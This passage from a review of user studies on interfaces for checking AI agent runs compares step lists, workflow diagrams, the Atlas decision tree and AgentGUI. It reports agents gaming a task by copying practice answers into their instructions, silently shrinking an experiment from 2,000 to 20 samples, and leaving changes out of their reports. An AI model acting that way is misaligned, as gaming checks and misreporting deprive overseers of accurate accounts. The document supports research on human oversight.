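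Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary list of steps. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. In the table, g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, with a correction for small samples. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

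| Measure | List of steps | New interface | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.23 |

People judged two more of the 48 answers correctly with the new interface. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so both extra correct judgements were of right answers. People caught wrong answers about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but the margin of error for that saving includes zero.

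The change in confidence is more worrying. With the list of steps, people felt much less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, so doubt was a useful signal to check again. With the new interface, this difference disappeared. There were only 11 missed errors with each display, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed, since the ticks are easy to see and could be wrong. They also point out that many participants redid the task themselves using the web, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy between the displays. Several participants said they wouldn't do that in everyday life.

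People can also be highly confident in wrong results when using other interfaces. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants had been told in the instructions that these checks covered only the basics. They failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was barely higher when they had fixed the defect.

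Time was a better indicator. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also somewhat informative, averaging 4.1 when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. So it may be better for reviewers to ask themselves how carefully they checked than how sure they are.

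These participants were at the computer throughout, so the study doesn't show what effect being away would have. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. The caution that a failure produces may not last long, which matters to anyone reviewing several runs in a row, but the numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty.

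### When a diagram of the run helps

A different kind of diagram did improve accuracy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, describe Trace2Flow, a program that turns a finished run into a workflow, with a box for each operation and lines for the data that passes between them. It works in three steps:

1. Match the agent's tool calls to known operations, such as listing files or writing to a spreadsheet, and keep an example of what each one returned.
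2. Have a language model reconstruct the run from these operations and work out which results fed into which later steps.
3. Convert this into a diagram, checking that each connection joins an output to a suitable input.

A user can click on a box to see what went in and what came out, and can run that step again.

Twenty people who used AI agents at least once a week reviewed runs from invented workplace scenarios. They watched a replay of the agent and then judged whether it had completed the task successfully. In some sessions they had only the chat window, which showed the final result and a checklist of the agent's progress. In others they could also open the workflow. They judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the workflow and 7 of 23 without it, a statistically significant difference.

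The benefit depended on what had gone wrong.

| Fault | Correct with chat only | Correct with the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions swapped the destinations of two groups of articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The instructions left out one of three lists the task required | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added old customer reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted an invented place on a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

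The first two faults changed the shape of the diagram. One participant saw branches leading to the first and second sheets of the spreadsheet and realised that there should be a third. The invented place left the shape unchanged, because the agent had read the CV, compared it with the criteria and recorded a verdict, as it should. Only somebody who questioned the place name would have caught the mistake.

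This probably explains much of the contrast with the flowchart, which had the worst results in the earlier study. Agents that answer questions from the web can easily misread or overlook something on a page, and a diagram of their actions doesn't show that. The flowchart was also compared with two other summaries and a full list of steps, whereas the workflow was compared with a chat window that gave very little information about the process.

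How people used the workflow also mattered. They judged correctly in 17 of the 23 sessions in which they compared different sources, such as the instructions and the output, but in only 1 of the 10 in which they looked at the output alone. One person saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet, and assumed that the agent had done the job. In both sessions where people looked only at the workflow, they were wrong. Careful people may be more likely both to compare sources and to find mistakes, so comparing sources may not explain all of the difference.

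The main weakness of the experiment is that every run contained a fault, so it can't show how often the workflow would lead people to reject good work. Somebody who always answered "no, this went wrong" would have scored 100%, and a display that just made people more suspicious would have looked like a success. Suspicion can't be the whole explanation, though, because participants with the workflow also recalled 94% of the agent's main steps, compared with 78% without it, and answered 82% of questions about the process correctly, compared with 57%.

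Diagrams don't always improve understanding, either. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) gave eight developers a live diagram of a software project that highlighted the parts an agent had changed, while eight others had only a chat window. After three tasks, the two groups scored similarly overall on a test of their understanding of the project, but the developers with the diagram reported more mental demand and less trust in the agent. This result doesn't contradict the one for Trace2Flow, because the diagram showed the software instead of the run and the developers were present while the agent worked.

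### The directions an agent did not take

A workflow shows what an agent did, but researchers who send an agent to investigate an open question often also want to know what it decided against. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agent runs lasted from a few minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why, and many spent an hour or more making sense of one run.

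Some of the decisions they missed were serious. One person found out by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another confirmed that the agent had followed the plan, and only later discovered a programming error that had affected the result. People with the flowchart made the same mistake. A third described choices between directions as "a matter of taste" and wanted the agent to point them out.

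Atlas is a workspace designed to address these problems. It draws a run as a tree with the research question at the root. Each turn by the agent is a point on the tree, and clicking on it opens a card that explains what the agent did and how this was meant to help answer the question. Branches from each point show directions that the agent pursued, deferred as still worth exploring, or ruled out for a reason that the tree displays. Atlas also shows the run's papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings in six arrangements, including a table, a timeline and a graph of how they relate.

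The tree comes from the agent's own account. The agent has instructions to record at each turn what it chose, deferred and ruled out, and in some phases to list two or three deferred options unless only one path is plausible. A few of the deferred options may therefore be there mainly to satisfy that instruction. The recorded reasons also have the weaknesses of any explanation an agent gives for its own choices.

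To test Atlas, Suh and colleagues had 14 researchers each submit two questions from their own work. An agent worked on each question for 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 artefacts, most of them papers it had found. Each person then spent about 20 minutes reviewing one run in Atlas and another in an ordinary workspace with a chat window and a file viewer. The chat transcript in the ordinary workspace also listed the deferred and ruled-out directions, so the two workspaces differed mainly in how they arranged the information.

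| Participants' ratings (median) | Ordinary workspace | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the agent's decisions (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Making sense of the artefacts (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Workload (0 to 20, lower is better) | 12.0 | 8.8 |

All 14 people preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided, and 13 preferred it overall. Several had hardly noticed the rejected directions in the transcript, and eight treated the branches as a list of things to try next. The tree helped less with judging whether the work had served the research question, and five people rated the two workspaces equally on this. Three people found it easier to keep their place in the ordinary workspace.

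By chance, the runs that people reviewed in the ordinary workspace were larger, averaging 190 artefacts compared with 151 in Atlas. This may explain some of the difference in workload.

Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not test whether anybody's conclusions about a run were correct. Every participant also felt more confident about what to do next with Atlas, but without such a test, the ratings don't show whether this reflects better understanding or the unjustified confidence that the green ticks seem to have produced.

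The best evidence that the tree can help someone correct a mistake is a single case, from one of the six participants who kept using Atlas for about a week. This participant had understood from a chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to obtain the intended dataset.

### Finding facts about a run

Sometimes a returning person only needs a fact, such as which files the agent created or how it spent its time. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight people could find such facts in four recorded runs lasting 19 to 40 minutes each. In two of the runs, an agent trained a program to classify medical images. In the other two, it improved the instructions for a model that answered medical questions. Each person reviewed two runs, one in AgentGUI and one in the agent's standard viewer, and answered 14 or 15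 factual questions about each.

AgentGUI and the standard viewer contained the same kinds of information. AgentGUI separates it into a feed of the agent's activity, a chart of how long each part took, a list of files and a record of commands. People took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the standard viewer. They answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the standard viewer, though one person's score of 50% with the standard viewer accounts for part of that difference. They also reported less effort and frustration with AgentGUI. The time savings were clearest for questions about files and durations, which have their own pages in AgentGUI.

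With eight participants, these figures are rough, but they do measure performance. People can know many facts about a run without knowing whether its result is any good. In one of the recorded runs, the agent broke the rules of the task by copying answers to the practice questions into the instructions it was writing. The instructions then scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the final test. Somebody could correctly list the files from this run and still think the agent had done well. The quiz also told people where to look for each answer, and a person coming back to her own project doesn't get that help.

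### Which display suits which question

These studies give some idea of what each display is good for, but they used different tasks, faults and comparisons, so their results can't be used to rank the displays by accuracy.

| Display | Question it suits | Main evidence | Whose task, and were they away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of steps | What exactly happened at this point? | People caught about half of the wrong answers | They imagined having set the task and returned |
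| Requirements and assumptions | Does the result fit the request, and what did the agent take for granted? | Same accuracy as the list, perhaps faster | They imagined having set the task and returned |
| Workflow | Did the agent do every step and send the results to the right place? | 15 of 23 correct judgements, against 7 of 23 with chat | The researchers set the task, and people watched a replay |
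| Decision tree | What else could the agent have tried, and why didn't it? | Ratings only | Their own research questions, and they had not watched |
| Separate feeds for activity, time and files | When did this happen, and which files did it affect? | Faster, and probably more accurate, on factual questions | The researchers set the task, and people read a recording |

Dora might need several of these. If a workflow included the program that sends the emails, she could open that step and see fourteen real addresses. The shorter grace period could appear in a list of assumptions, if whoever or whatever wrote the list recognised it as an assumption. A decision tree would show the abandoned attempt to keep the two jobs from running together, which is interesting but less urgent.

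The people who tested Atlas were the most like real returning users, because they asked their own questions and hadn't watched the runs. But the researchers started the runs for them and added standard limits to the questions. Atlas is also the only display with no measure of accuracy, so there is no good evidence on how often people reach the right verdict when they return to a run they started themselves. The experiments that measured accuracy or speed most directly had only eight to twenty people reviewing finished runs, so one or two unusual participants could noticeably change the results.

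Atlas's popularity doesn't show that people judge runs more accurately with it. In the naval experiment of 2005, people kept pressing the replay button although it made them slower. Atlas may well be better than that replay, but people's preference for it isn't enough to show this.

### Why not just ask the agent?

New displays take time to learn, and a returning person can often ask the agent a question instead. Suh and colleagues reply that this works when she knows what she is looking for, but that much of the task is finding out what deserves her attention. Dora would probably ask whether borrowers still get two reminders, but she has no reason to ask about the grace period because she doesn't know that anything happened to it.

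The Atlas experiment gives this argument some support. People in the ordinary workspace could ask the agent for summaries, explanations and charts, but still felt they understood its decisions less well than with Atlas. One participant who used Atlas first said that in the ordinary workspace, "I need to be precise in my prompting" to get the same information. But these are again participants' own ratings, and 20 minutes with an unfamiliar run may not be enough time to ask good questions.

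A better question for Dora to type would be, "What did you decide that I might have decided differently?" She can ask this without knowing anything about the run, and the answer might well include the grace period. None of these studies compared open questions like this with a display, but such questions could do most of what the decision tree does with much less effort.

Dora would then have to judge the answer, which is another summary by a model, and agents' reports already leave out most of what they did. If the agent mentions the grace period but not the emails, she can't tell from the answer that something is missing. The decision tree has the same weakness because it also depends on what the agent wrote down. A workflow is somewhat safer because it starts from the tool calls, although a language model still assembles it. Dora would do best to treat the agent's answer as a list of places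 to look, and then compare it with the diff and the log.
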